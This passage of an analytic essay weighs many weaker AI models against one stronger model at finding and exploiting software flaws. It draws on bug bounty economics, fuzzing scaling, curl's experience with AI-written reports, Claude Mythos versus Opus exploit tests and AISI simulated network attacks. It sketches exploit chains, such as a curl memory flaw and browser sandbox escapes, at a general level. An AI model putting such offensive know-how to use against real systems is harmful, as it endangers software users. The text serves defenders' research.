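It is uncertain how much the number of bugs found grows with crowd size. The data cover only paid rewards, so they probably omit researchers who searched and found nothing. Programmes with many flaws and generous rewards also attract more people. Either factor could make bugs rise in proportion to researchers even if each additional person adds less than the one before. Existing programmes also received fewer reports in months when others opened, so some researchers may have stopped because a newer programme looked more promising.

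Even so, the contrast between a tired veteran and a newcomer also applies to AI models. Running more copies of one model is like having the same researcher keep searching for a long time, while adding a different model is more like bringing in a new researcher.

### Stars and occasional contributors

On Wooyun, a Chinese platform for reporting flaws in websites, the top contributors made only 2 to 4% of the reports, according to Dark Reading's *Diverse White Hat Community Leads To Diverse Vuln Disclosures*, which covers research by Mingyi Zhao. The research concludes that attracting more people is as helpful as rewarding the best. In a later study of Wooyun and HackerOne, Zhao and colleagues (2015) found that programmes with higher rewards received more reports, although many organisations received fewer over time.

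In some large open-source projects, a minority of reporters submits a larger share of the reports. *Who are Vulnerability Reporters?* covers 4,756 flaws in Mozilla's software, the Apache web server, the PHP language and the Linux kernel. About 80% of the reports came from 20% of the reporters. The productive reporters specialised in particular projects and types of flaw, but first-time reporters still made a significant share of each year's reports in all four projects.

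The two results are compatible, because the top fifth in the second study is still a large group of more than 400 people and organisations. The type of software probably matters too. Many websites share flaws that a beginner can learn to recognise, but finding a flaw in the Linux kernel usually requires knowing how the affected part of the kernel works.

### What a crowd costs

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) compared the bounties for two web browsers, Google's Chrome and Mozilla's Firefox. Over about three years, Google paid roughly $580,000 for 501 Chrome bounties and Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190 Firefox bounties, according to iTnews' *Study finds bug bounties an economic incentive*. That is an average of about $1,160 per bounty for Chrome and $3,000 for Firefox.

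Part of the difference comes from how the two programmes paid. Infopackets' *Google, Mozilla Save Cash with Bug Bounty Programs* explains that Firefox paid a flat $3,000, while Chrome paid between $500 and $10,000 depending on the flaw. The chance of a large reward made Chrome's programme much more popular, even though its average payment was lower.

The rewards came to $485 a day for Chrome and $658 for Firefox. Network Computing quotes a calculation that one developer on a browser security team cost about $500 a day, assuming a $100,000 salary plus 50% for overheads. At that total of $150,000 a year, the developer would have to find about 130 flaws a year to match Chrome's cost per flaw, or 50 to match Firefox's. Network Computing reports the study's conclusion that bounties were 2 to 100 times as cost-effective as hiring.

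These figures leave out the time staff spend reading reports and fixing flaws. They also leave out the time of everyone who searched without success, because a bounty programme pays only for results. Finding the flaws behind Chrome's 501 bounties may have taken far more hours than one developer could work. Defenders who run thousands of AI models would have to pay for the failed searches too, so crowds of AI models may not be as cheap as human crowds.

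### More machines for the same search

Automated testing shows the effect of using many copies of the same searcher instead of a varied crowd. A fuzzer feeds huge numbers of partly random inputs to other software and records which ones make it crash. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) used two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs to study how the results grow with the number of machines.

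More machines find the same flaws proportionally faster. On one set of test programs, 512 machines would take less than a minute to find what one machine finds in 5 hours and 40 minutes. Finding new flaws in the same time requires far more machines, because each additional flaw multiplies the number needed.

Suppose 1,000 machines find 20 flaws in a month and every doubling adds 2 more. Then 32,000 machines, which is 5 doublings, would find the original 20 in less than a day but only 30 in a full month. Matching a better tool that finds 40 would take 10 doublings, or about a million machines.

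As with repeated attempts by a language model, the returns shrink because some targets are much harder to hit than others. A flaw that one input in a million triggers will probably appear within a few million inputs, while a one-in-a-billion flaw takes a thousand times as many. If the remaining flaws are spread evenly over these levels of difficulty, each doubling of the number of inputs finds about the same number of new flaws.

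Böhme and Falk give an example based on Google, which had more than 25,000 machines running fuzzers. They imagine that these machines stop finding anything new and that a hundred times as many, 2.5 million, then find five more critical flaws in a month. After Google fixes those, an attacker with the same fuzzer and 250 million machines would find at most another five. An attacker with 5 million would find about 0.75 on average. (Böhme and Falk put the attacker's chance of finding a flaw at 15% or less, which seems to be the chance for one particular flaw out of the five.)

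The researchers timed one machine and estimated the times for more machines by dividing by the number of machines. This assumes that the machines lose no time coordinating, so finding new flaws takes more machine time than estimated. The pattern also varied between programs. By these estimates, 64 machines would reach no more of the code of Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, in 45 minutes than 8 machines would. In another program, libxml2, progress suddenly sped up after a long search.

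Each new flaw takes more searching to find than the last, which helps whoever searches first. Once defenders have fixed everything their machines can find, an attacker using the same method needs far more computation to find another flaw. But someone who understands the code may easily see a flaw that only one random input in a trillion would trigger, so a better attacker doesn't necessarily face the same increase in effort.

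### curl and the cost of sorting reports

Confirming a written report takes much longer than confirming a fuzzer's crash, and somebody has to read the report even if it is wrong. This problem became severe for curl, a free program and library for transferring data that has perhaps 30 billion installations.

curl started paying bounties in April 2019. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, counts 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards, or at least $1,150 per flaw, close to Chrome's average. More than 15% of the reports used to be real. In 2025, as people began sending in long, plausible and false reports written by AI, the share fell below 5%. curl stopped paying at the end of January 2026.

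Stenberg had tried other measures first. According to LWN, a Linux news site, he asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they soon stopped admitting it. Anyone he banned could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. But *curl Removes Bug Bounties* (2026) quotes a report that Stenberg already knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted submissions that had led to corrections.

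To the curl team's surprise, the false reports largely disappeared after March, but the total number of reports doubled, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026).

| Period | Reports to curl | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | – | Over 15% |
| 2025 | About twice the 2024 rate | Below 5% |
| Spring 2026 | 4 to 5 times the 2024 rate | 15–16% |

Removing the payments may have discouraged people who were only guessing. The AI tools were also improving, and curl's figures can't separate the two causes. But reports kept increasing after the payments ended, so money can't have been the only reason people sent them.

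Better reports did not reduce the total work. If checking a report takes four hours, the team spends 80 hours on checking for each real flaw at a 5% success rate, and about 26 hours at 15.5%. But twice as many reports still take twice as many hours to check, and every real flaw then needs a patch, an investigation of when it first appeared and a published advisory. *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026), written in May when curl was getting more than one report a day, describes Stenberg spending almost all his working time on these reports.

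The curl team refused all vulnerability reports throughout July. Stenberg (2026) says in *What the bliss taught us* that nothing went wrong as far as anyone knew, although a flaw that attackers had found and kept secret would not have shown up yet. The flood of reports continued afterwards. From 26 October 2026, people have to report minor flaws in public so that more volunteers can help assess them. Stenberg accepts that this also gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the flaws.

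The quiet July fits an argument in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) that many reports are worth little. The project's developers might have found the flaw in time, or attackers might not have found it while the software was still in use. A fix can also do harm by drawing attackers' attention to a flaw they had missed. By this reasoning, defenders should care most about the flaws attackers would soon find, and a count of bugs doesn't show how many of those there are.

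Proposed changes to curl's code caused much less trouble than vulnerability reports. About 200 automatic jobs test each change, and developers don't have to look at it until it passes. Many weak contributors are manageable when a machine can reject their mistakes. For vulnerability reports, Stenberg asks for a script that triggers the flaw, so the sender does some of the checking.

### Different people with the same tools

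By 2026, almost every report to curl involved AI in some way, so the crowd may have become less varied than its size suggests. Stenberg noticed very detailed duplicates that people working alone would not have produced, and he warns that a new report may be one the team has already seen seven times. Whenever curl announces a set of fixes, many researchers give them to their models and ask them to find similar mistakes, so a large part of the crowd searches the same places.

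The duplicates haven't stopped the crowd from finding new flaws. In June 2026, curl fixed 18 vulnerabilities in one release, one of them 25 years old, as Paganini (2026) reports in *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet*. AISLE, a company that searches for flaws with AI, found 6 of the 18, the most of any security organisation, by a count that seems to be its own. A month earlier, Stenberg had said that a first scan by Anthropic's Claude Mythos found only one minor flaw. Comparing one scan by a strong model with weeks of searching by many people and tools isn't fair, but the model did leave many flaws for others to find.

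The age of that bug counts against a literal reading of Raymond's claim. curl's code has been public for almost thirty years and has had unusually careful review, yet the flaw remained for 25 years. Enough reviewers may eventually find every bug, but that is little help to defenders who need to find them by a deadline.

Most of what the AI-assisted crowd finds is minor. Stenberg says many of the newer reports describe strange sequences of commands or combinations of options that nobody is likely to use. An AI system can try many of these, so the crowd checks many more cases, but curl's users gain little from the fixes.

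### Flaws that need an expert

Elite researchers, by contrast, look for serious flaws in widely used software. Google's Project Zero employs full-time specialists to do this, including in other companies' products. At Pwn2Own contests, teams win prizes by demonstrating working attacks on fully updated phones, browsers and other products. This often takes more than one flaw. In a modern browser, the first flaw may only let an attacker run code inside a sandbox, a closed-off area with few permissions. The attacker may need a second flaw to get out of the sandbox and a third to take control of the operating system.

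Some evidence suggests that researchers who persist find more serious flaws. In the HackerOne data, a researcher's total reward rose in proportion to the number of bugs found raised to the power 1.40, which implies that a tenth bug paid about 3.4 times as much as a first. Very few people found that many in one programme, and those who did were probably among the best. So an expert's tenth find is worth more than any one of a crowd's many first finds.

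curl allows a rough comparison on one piece of software. It grades flaws as low, medium, high or critical, and despite all the reports it had published only two high-severity ones between 2021 and the summer of 2026, Stenberg (2026) writes. In September, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a third, found with the company's OSS Scanner.

To exploit this flaw, a malicious server interrupts an upload, and curl discards the record of the transfer but keeps a pointer to where it was in memory. While shutting down, curl sends the server a request that reveals curl's own memory addresses, which modern systems randomise to make attacks harder. The server replies with data that lands in the old location, and curl then runs code the attacker chose. Stenberg considers a crash much more likely than a successful attack, because the upload has to be about the right size and memory laid out in just the right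 way.

Finding this flaw required seeing how the server, the application and curl would interact over the whole sequence, and the large crowd with its own AI tools had not reported it. But this is a single case, and we cannot tell how much of the discovery was due to Tong's skill and how much to the scanner. The scanner also does not find only deep flaws. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that 5 of the scanner's 45 findings were vulnerabilities and 36 were ordinary bugs.

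Whether a crowd can match an expert at combining flaws depends on whether its members share what they find. Suppose an attack needs one flaw in each of three layers, and an expert has an 80% chance of finding each, while a weaker researcher has a 20% chance. The expert finds all three 51% of the time and the weaker researcher 0.8% of the time. If weaker researchers work alone, one of them must find all three flaws, and it takes 90 of them to match the expert's chance. If they pool their finds, it takes 8. Bounty programmes usually keep reports private until the flaw is fixed, so their crowds are more like researchers working alone. A company running its own AI models could let them share everything they find.

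This assumes that the weaker researchers succeed or fail independently and that no layer is a blind spot for all of them.

Defenders have an easier task because they only need to break the chain. If an attack relies on three flaws and 8 weaker researchers each have an independent 20% chance of finding each flaw, the group finds at least one 99.5% of the time. Fixing that flaw stops the attack until the attacker finds another in the same layer. A crowd that could never build the attack itself might therefore still prevent it, if one of the flaws is easy enough to find and the fix reaches users in time.

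## Small models and Claude Mythos on the same software bugs

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but limited access to selected partners because it considered the model unusually good at breaking into software. Within days, other companies were running cheaper models on some of the flaws Mythos had found. This is close to a direct test of whether many weaker models can replace a stronger one, but every company involved had something to sell, and some gave their models much more help than others did.

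*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares Mythos with two weaker models that Anthropic already sold, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points (places where a program accepts outside data) in roughly a thousand open-source projects. It graded the worst crash from each run on five tiers, from a basic crash to complete control of the program.

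Opus and Sonnet each reached tier 1 between 150 and 175 times, tier 2 about 100 times and tier 3 once. Mythos produced 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2 and a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and it took full control of ten programs. At the two lowest tiers, Mythos produced two to four times as many crashes as either weaker model, depending on whether the weaker models' tier-1 counts include their tier-2 crashes.

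The test can't show how many runs of the weaker models would match one Mythos run at taking full control of a program, because the weaker models never succeeded. A true success rate of about 3 in 7,000 could still produce no successes in 7,000 runs. At that rate, Opus would need a little over three times as many runs to take control of ten programs, but if its true rate is zero, no number of runs would be enough.

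Anthropic had a commercial interest in making Mythos look impressive, and outsiders couldn't check most of its claims because over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched. But Anthropic also sells Opus, so it had less reason than a competitor to make Opus look bad.

### How many attempts by Opus equal one by Mythos

A second test is better for estimating an exchange rate. Opus 4.6 had earlier found crashes in the part of Firefox 147 that runs JavaScript. Anthropic gave each model 50 categories of these crashes, according to the system card for Mythos, a document describing its tests of the model. The model had to turn a crash into an exploit, a working attack that runs the attacker's own code. Anthropic ran 250 trials, five starting from each category. The test left out the browser's sandbox and some other defences, so a successful exploit wouldn't have been enough to take over a real user's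 computer.

Mythos succeeded in 181 trials and Opus in 2. *Firefox 147*, a summary of the system card, reports these as 72.4% and 0.8%. It also reports that Opus achieved partial control in another 36 trials, compared with 29 for Mythos, so Opus often got close without finishing.

If every trial by Opus had the same independent 0.8% chance of success, the number of attempts needed to match one by Mythos would be

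log(1 − 0.724) / log(1 − 0.008) ≈ 160

With only two successes to go on, the true number could be anywhere between about 45 and 1,300.

The calculation also assumes that Opus can succeed from every starting point. Suppose instead that it has a 20% chance from two of the 50 and no chance from the rest. Its average is still 0.8%, but it can't succeed from more than 4% of the starting points, however often it tries.

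According to the system card, models could choose a different crash from the one they started with, and nearly every successful run used the same two flaws. The 250 trials may therefore have been more like 250 attempts at one problem than five attempts at each of 50. For someone who needs a single exploit, 160 attempts is a reasonable estimate, but if that flaw is repaired, Opus may not be able to exploit another. Anthropic found that Mythos could exploit four different flaws, while Opus could exploit only one, and not reliably.

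Sonnet 4.6 did better when Anthropic removed the two most useful flaws from the test. Anthropic suspects that Sonnet had recognised them as promising but couldn't exploit them, and that it explored the other flaws more thoroughly once they were gone. If so, repeated attempts by a weaker model can all fail in the same way, and the formula underestimates how many attempts the model needs.

Opus was much closer to Mythos on CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 known flaws. The model reads a description of each flaw and must write an input that triggers it. With one attempt at each, Mythos solved 83% and Opus 67%. By the same formula, 1.6 attempts by Opus match one by Mythos, though the true number is probably higher because some flaws are much harder than others. The number of Opus attempts needed to match one by Mythos thus ranges from about 2 for triggering a described flaw to about 160 for exploiting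 one.

The gap reappeared in a later generation of models. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on both the Firefox test and the open-source test.

### Eight small models and one function

AISLE sells a system that finds and repairs software flaws. The system can use models from any company, so AISLE benefits if customers believe that the system matters more than the model. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, tested small, cheap models on two of Anthropic's best-known examples.

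The first was a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, which copied data from the network into a fixed-size space without checking that it would fit. Fort gave eight models only the function containing the flaw and a note on what it does and where its data come from. All eight found the flaw with a single call and no tools. The smallest used 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

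The second example, a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, is much harder to spot because it combines several mistakes that are harmless on their own. GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, explained the whole flaw and proposed essentially the correct fix. Kimi K2 explained most of it. The other six models missed important parts, and one of them, Qwen3 32B, called the code robust.

A reader then pointed out that one of the small models still reported the FreeBSD flaw in the repaired code. Fort ran six models three times on each version of the function. They reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the original, but also in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code, and only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time on both versions.

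A detector that flags every flawed function and two thirds of the sound ones is nearly useless. A flag raises the odds that a function is flawed by a factor of only 1.5. At that rate, the detector would raise more than 23,000 false alarms in a codebase of 35,000 files. Ordinary code would probably cause fewer, because it looks less like flawed code than the repaired functions in the test do, but the test doesn't show how many fewer.

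The choice of code also made the task easier. A commenter on the LessWrong discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos* compared the task to telling a needle from a single straw, when the real problem is finding the needle in a haystack.

Fort responds that cheap models can search all of the code. He compares them to a "thousand adequate detectives" who can check every file, and expects them to catch more bugs than a single genius who can only check a few likely places. This is the argument for search again, and someone still has to sort the true reports from the false ones.

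But Anthropic also ran many copies of Mythos. It started them on different files, beginning with those most likely to contain flaws, and had another copy check the reports. It found the OpenBSD flaw in a series of a thousand runs, which cost less than $20,000 in total and also produced several dozen other findings. The choice is therefore between many runs of weaker models and fewer, but still many, runs of a stronger one.

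Fort also asked the models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw. All of them gave plausible answers, but none had to produce a working attack. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an EA Forum post, compares this to describing a lockpick without making one, and says people cited the study for much more than it had shown. Fort himself had written that the tests didn't show small models finding and exploiting the flaw on their own.

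### Whole files and pieces of files

Semgrep, another security company, gave models less help. Its *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus on the same two flaws. For each flaw, each model made eight attempts with the whole file and eight with only the function containing the flaw. None of the 80 whole-file attempts was fully correct, although some were partly right.

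Semgrep criticises AISLE for giving the models prompts that practically explained the flaw. It concludes that a conventional program should first pick out suspicious code for the language model to examine. Semgrep has its own commercial interest in that conclusion, because it sells a code scanner.

Vidoc Security, which also sells a product for finding flaws, got better results from two of the same models. Vidoc's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes a process where one agent divides a file into pieces and a separate agent examines each piece. These agents can also read the rest of the project.

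The table shows how many attempts found each flaw at least in part. Semgrep ran and graded the tests in the first two columns of results, and Vidoc ran and graded those in the third.

| Model and flaw | Whole file | Function alone | File in pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, FreeBSD | 7 of 8, after a wrong first answer | 8 of 8 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4, FreeBSD | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 3 of 3 |
| Opus 4.6, OpenBSD | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8, one complete | 3 of 3 |
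| GPT-5.4, OpenBSD | 2 of 8, only in passing | 8 of 8, none complete | 0 of 3 |

Opus never found the OpenBSD flaw when it read the whole file at once, but found it every time with Vidoc's process. A model that seems unable to find a flaw may therefore be able to find it if someone presents the code differently. Dividing the file might have helped more than running Opus on the whole file a thousand more times.

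GPT-5.4 still missed the OpenBSD flaw under Vidoc's process. Both models found a flaw in Botan, an encryption library, in all three attempts, but had only partial success with flaws in the video library FFmpeg and in wolfSSL, another encryption library. Vidoc did not try to build exploits. Its two models were among the best available to the public at the time, so its results are weak evidence about the very small models that AISLE used.

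Semgrep's results offer some support for mixing models. When reading whole files, Qwen pointed to the right function in OpenBSD all eight times but the right one in FreeBSD only once. Opus never pointed to the right function in OpenBSD but did so seven times in FreeBSD.

Repeated attempts might also help. GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw in two of its eight whole-file attempts. At that rate, ten attempts would find it at least once about 94% of the time. Semgrep says that running a model ten times makes financial sense if it costs a tenth as much. But in the other six attempts, GPT-5.4 reported something else, and a user who didn't know the answer would have to work out which reports to believe.

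The testers at all three companies knew which file to examine. Vidoc's process cost up to $30 per file, so applying it to all 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel could cost about $1 million.

### A cheap scanner for a whole kernel

Fort then tested his argument about detectives in a follow-up, *System Over Model*, without telling the models where to look. He used a simple scanner that goes through every file in a codebase. For each file, a cheap model writes a briefing on what the code does, uses the briefing to look for flaws, and reviews its own findings several times to reject the doubtful ones. The model can search the rest of the project for text but can't run code.

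Fort first tried the scanner on the file with the FreeBSD flaw, running each of six models three times. The models found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and raised only one false alarm in 18 runs on the repaired file. GPT-OSS-20b had wrongly reported a flaw in the repaired function in all three of its earlier runs but never did so with the scanner, so the extra review seems to have helped. The scanner's instructions probably helped too, because Fort had written them mainly for this broad type of flaw.

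He then used it with GPT-5.4 nano to scan the entire FreeBSD kernel, which has about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of code. The scan took ten hours and produced hundreds of findings. Fort used stronger coding assistants to examine the 30 to 40 highest-ranked findings, and several turned out to be real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one of them, and the project's security team was investigating another that was about 26 years old. All of that weekend's scans and tests cost less than $100 in model use.

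This is better evidence that using many weaker models can help than the test on a single function, because a very cheap model found previously unreported bugs. But Fort didn't yet know how serious the most important ones were, and the $100 excludes the time people spent checking the findings. He also says that the scanner reliably detected only a handful of 15 flaws that AISLE had earlier found in OpenSSL, and that some of the others went undetected by all six of his models. Nobody ran Mythos on the same version of the kernel, so the scan can't show what the cheap model missed.

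The number of attempts the weaker side can afford depends heavily on price. Fort guesses that Mythos costs five times as much per token as Opus 4.6 and about 100 times as much as GPT-5.4 nano. If attempts use the same number of tokens, the 160 attempts by Opus would cost 32 times as much as one by Mythos. A model at a hundredth of Mythos's price could make 100 attempts for the cost of one by Mythos, but its chance of producing a Firefox exploit is probably far below that of Opus.

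### Can defenders buy security with tokens?

In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (April 2026), Drew Breunig argued that security was coming to depend on spending. The UK's AI Security Institute had found in tests that models kept making progress in a simulated network attack as their token budgets grew. Breunig reasoned that if this continued, defenders would have to spend more tokens looking for flaws than attackers would. He compared this to proof of work, in which cryptocurrency miners compete to find a number by trial and error, and whoever does the most computing usually wins. Companies that rely on the same open-source software could pool their spending to protect it.

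Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database, disagrees. On his blog, antirez, he points out that a miner who keeps trying is certain to succeed eventually, whereas a model looking for a bug may never find one. Different runs follow different lines of thought at first, but a given model will consider only so many for a given piece of code. After that, more runs add nothing because the limit is the model's intelligence.

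His example is the OpenBSD flaw. A weak model may report one of the mistakes involved because it resembles other bugs, without understanding how the mistakes combine. A somewhat stronger model guesses less, so it is less likely to report anything, and only a much stronger one understands the flaw. This would explain why Qwen pointed to the right function in all of Semgrep's whole-file runs but never fully explained the flaw, while Opus never mentioned it.

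AISLE's results contradict part of this. Sanfilippo says he tried weak models himself and suggests readers test GPT-OSS-120b, the model that explained the whole flaw in Fort's test. Fort published the model's answer, but it came from a single call with the right function already isolated. Sanfilippo doesn't report how many times he tried or what he gave the models. Vidoc's three successes with Opus are harder for him to explain, because they show that a model much weaker than Mythos could find the flaw repeatedly.

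His claim that repeated runs soon stop finding new flaws has better evidence behind it. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) ran four models twice on the same web application. On average, a single run found 68% to 91% of the real flaws that the same model found across its two runs.

By one estimate, two runs had already found between 78% and 99% of the flaws each model could find. The estimate is based on how many flaws turned up in both runs, just as biologists estimate an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. It assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. If some are much harder, more remain, but finding them would take many more runs.

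Some flaws do seem to be out of reach. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) tested models on known flaws in four website plugins, using five prompts and three rounds. There was one flaw that every model found at least once and another that no model ever found. The test included Opus 4.6, which found 63% of the flaws on average, so strong and weak models alike missed that last flaw, at least with those prompts.

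Breunig's rule therefore works best while a model can still find new flaws in the code. Once it has found most of the flaws it can, defenders need a different model or a different way of presenting the code. An attacker with a better model doesn't face the same limit, so defenders using a weaker model may not be protected even if they spend more than the attacker.

### Naming a flaw and proving it

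These companies disagree mostly about whether a model can recognise a flaw. Proving that the flaw is real is a separate task, and weaker models are much worse at it.

*Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 versions of small open-weight models that could each run on a single graphics card. Each model received a description of a flaw and the source code, and had to write an input that crashed the flawed program but not the repaired one. Each version made three attempts at each of ten CyberGym tasks.

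Every version, including one with only 4 billion parameters, solved most of the six easier tasks. The models with 4 and 9 billion parameters solved none of the four harder ones, and the smallest model to make progress on them had 27 billion. In almost every run the researchers examined, including the failures, the model named the right function and correctly explained what was wrong. The descriptions made this easier, but in the failed runs the models still couldn't turn a correct explanation into a working input.

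An input that crashes the program is the best available way to verify a bug. When Opus 4.6 searched Firefox for memory errors, which a standard tool can confirm automatically, Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports, and every one was real. The weaker models that defenders would run in the largest numbers are also the least able to prove their findings. When a model can only describe possible flaws, someone else has to determine which ones are real.

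A larger budget doesn't help if a model stops before using it. In *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), a harder security benchmark, open-weight models solved fewer than 4% of the tasks. They reached the 90-minute limit in only 4.6% of cases, compared with 23.3% for the leading closed models, and used about a third as many tokens. Their failed inputs were also further from success. Only 9 of 2,179 caused even the wrong kind of crash, compared with 85 of 1,298 for the closed models. Defenders could restart a model that gives up early, but these failures give little reason to expect another attempt to succeed.

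The software around a model can make up for much of this, as Fort argues, but then the people who wrote the software may deserve the credit. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, planted nine flaws in a program and searched for them with a model of 1.2 billion parameters. The full system, which included hand-written patterns for spotting flaws and a collection of prepared test inputs, found all nine. Without those parts, the same model couldn't trigger any of the flaws and pointed to the right line of code for only two.

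It may not matter to defenders which part of the system finds the flaws. But people can only write patterns for kinds of flaw they already understand, so a system like this would be less useful against a rogue AI that discovered a new kind. Adding more copies of the small model wouldn't change that.

### Firefox and curl after the cheaper tools

Two real projects searched their code with weaker models before Mythos became available, and they had opposite experiences.

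Mozilla's scan of Firefox with Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security-sensitive bugs. An early version of Mythos then found another 271, according to an announcement quoted in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*. That is about 12 times as many, but Mozilla had also greatly improved its system for directing the models and filtering their reports. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) gives this improvement as much prominence as the new model. Mozilla had also found serious bugs using that system with models anyone could buy. In a fair comparison, both models would search the same version of Firefox with the same system and budget.

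Before Mythos scanned curl, three cheaper AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes over eight to ten months, including probably a dozen or more vulnerabilities, so there was less left to find. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how somebody with access to Mythos scanned the code in May 2026 and reported five vulnerabilities that the model had labelled as confirmed. The curl team accepted only one, of low severity. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos was much better than the earlier tools.

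He also points out that the comparison favours the earlier tools, because they ran when the easy bugs were still there to find. Still, if Mythos could find many serious flaws that weaker tools couldn't, it should have found some in curl. One scan is limited evidence, and a later scanner from Anthropic helped find a high-severity flaw in curl. Curl is also small, with about 176,000 lines of code. Firefox is far larger, so months of work with weaker tools would cover a much smaller share of it.

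These results suggest that defenders with weaker models should start early and search code they can cover completely. Carlini and colleagues also recommend starting before a better model is available. They report that Opus 4.6 found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked, though it could rarely exploit them.

Defenders can also make some flaws useless to attackers without finding them. After receiving several reports of attacks that escaped Firefox's sandbox in a similar way, Mozilla changed the browser's design to block that approach instead of fixing each flaw. When it later searched Firefox with AI models, it saw in the logs many attempts to escape by the same route, which the earlier change had stopped.

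## Older models with larger budgets in simulated network attacks

An intruder attacking a network usually has to take over one computer, use it to reach the next, and continue until they reach something valuable. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks to see how far a model can get alone. It measures progress at several token budgets, so readers can use its results to estimate how much extra computing an older model needs to match a newer one.

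AISI's best-known simulation, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines in four connected networks. The AI model being tested starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, ending with the theft of protected data. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete them, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

### Six steps for ten times the tokens

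*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each model generation got further than the last with the same number of tokens, and raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* added results for Mythos Preview, the first model to complete all 32 steps of a simulated network attack. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports later tests of a newer version of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

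| Model | Average steps, 10 million tokens | Average steps, up to 100 million | Attempts that finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.7 | – | – |
| Opus 4.6 | 9.8 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview | – | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | – | – | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | – | 3 of 10 |

Opus 4.6 completed about six more steps when given ten times as many tokens, but Mythos Preview still averaged six more than that. If the next tenfold increase also added six steps, Opus 4.6 would need about a billion tokens to match Mythos Preview's average.

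This is an extrapolation, because AISI stopped its runs at 100 million tokens. Opus was still improving at that point, so further progress is plausible, but the later steps are harder. Folkerts and colleagues estimated that an expert would need about 14 hours for the whole attack (AISI later raised this to 20 hours), including about 6 hours for the 22 steps completed in their best run. Under the original estimate, the first 22 steps would take an expert an average of about 16 minutes each and the last ten about 48 minutes each, so the gain from each tenfold increase in tokens probably shrinks.

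The older model's disadvantage would be smaller in money than in tokens. A run of 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Opus 4.6, so a billion would cost about $850. If Mythos costs five times as much per token, as Stanislav Fort guessed, its 100 million tokens cost about $425. Opus would then need ten times as many tokens as Mythos but cost about twice as much.

Much older models would need far larger budget increases to catch up. AISI ran GPT-4o only up to 10 million tokens, but a 59% gain from a tenfold increase would have added only one step. If every tenfold increase added one step, GPT-4o would need a hundred million times as many tokens to match Opus 4.6's 9.8 steps.

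An estimate from outside cybersecurity is close to the tenfold figure for Opus. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that a model trained with a tenth of another's computing needs about 14 times as many tokens to get the same score on graduate-level science questions (1.6 million rather than 111,000). Jones found a ratio of about 15 for the same difference in training in the board game Hex. The agreement may be a coincidence, and MIRI also found that extra tokens eventually stop helping a given model.

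### Equal averages and unequal chances of finishing

Even if Opus 4.6 reached an average of 22 steps, it might not finish as often as Mythos Preview. Three of Mythos Preview's ten attempts finished, and they account for 96 of its roughly 220 total steps. The other seven averaged about 18 steps, only two more than Opus. Most of Mythos Preview's lead therefore came from the three attempts that finished.

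With a larger budget, Opus might stop at step 22 every time and have the same average without ever completing the attack. Partial progress may be useless to someone who needs the final result.

However, ten attempts per model are too few to measure the chance of finishing. If Opus and Mythos Preview were equally likely to finish, Mythos Preview would still have all three successes about one time in ten. Opus's ten failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as 26%.

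When both models sometimes finish, the formula for repeated attempts gives the number of attempts the weaker model needs to match one by the stronger model. The first version of Mythos Preview finished 30% of the time and the newer version 60%, so 2.6 independent attempts by the first version would match one by the newer version.

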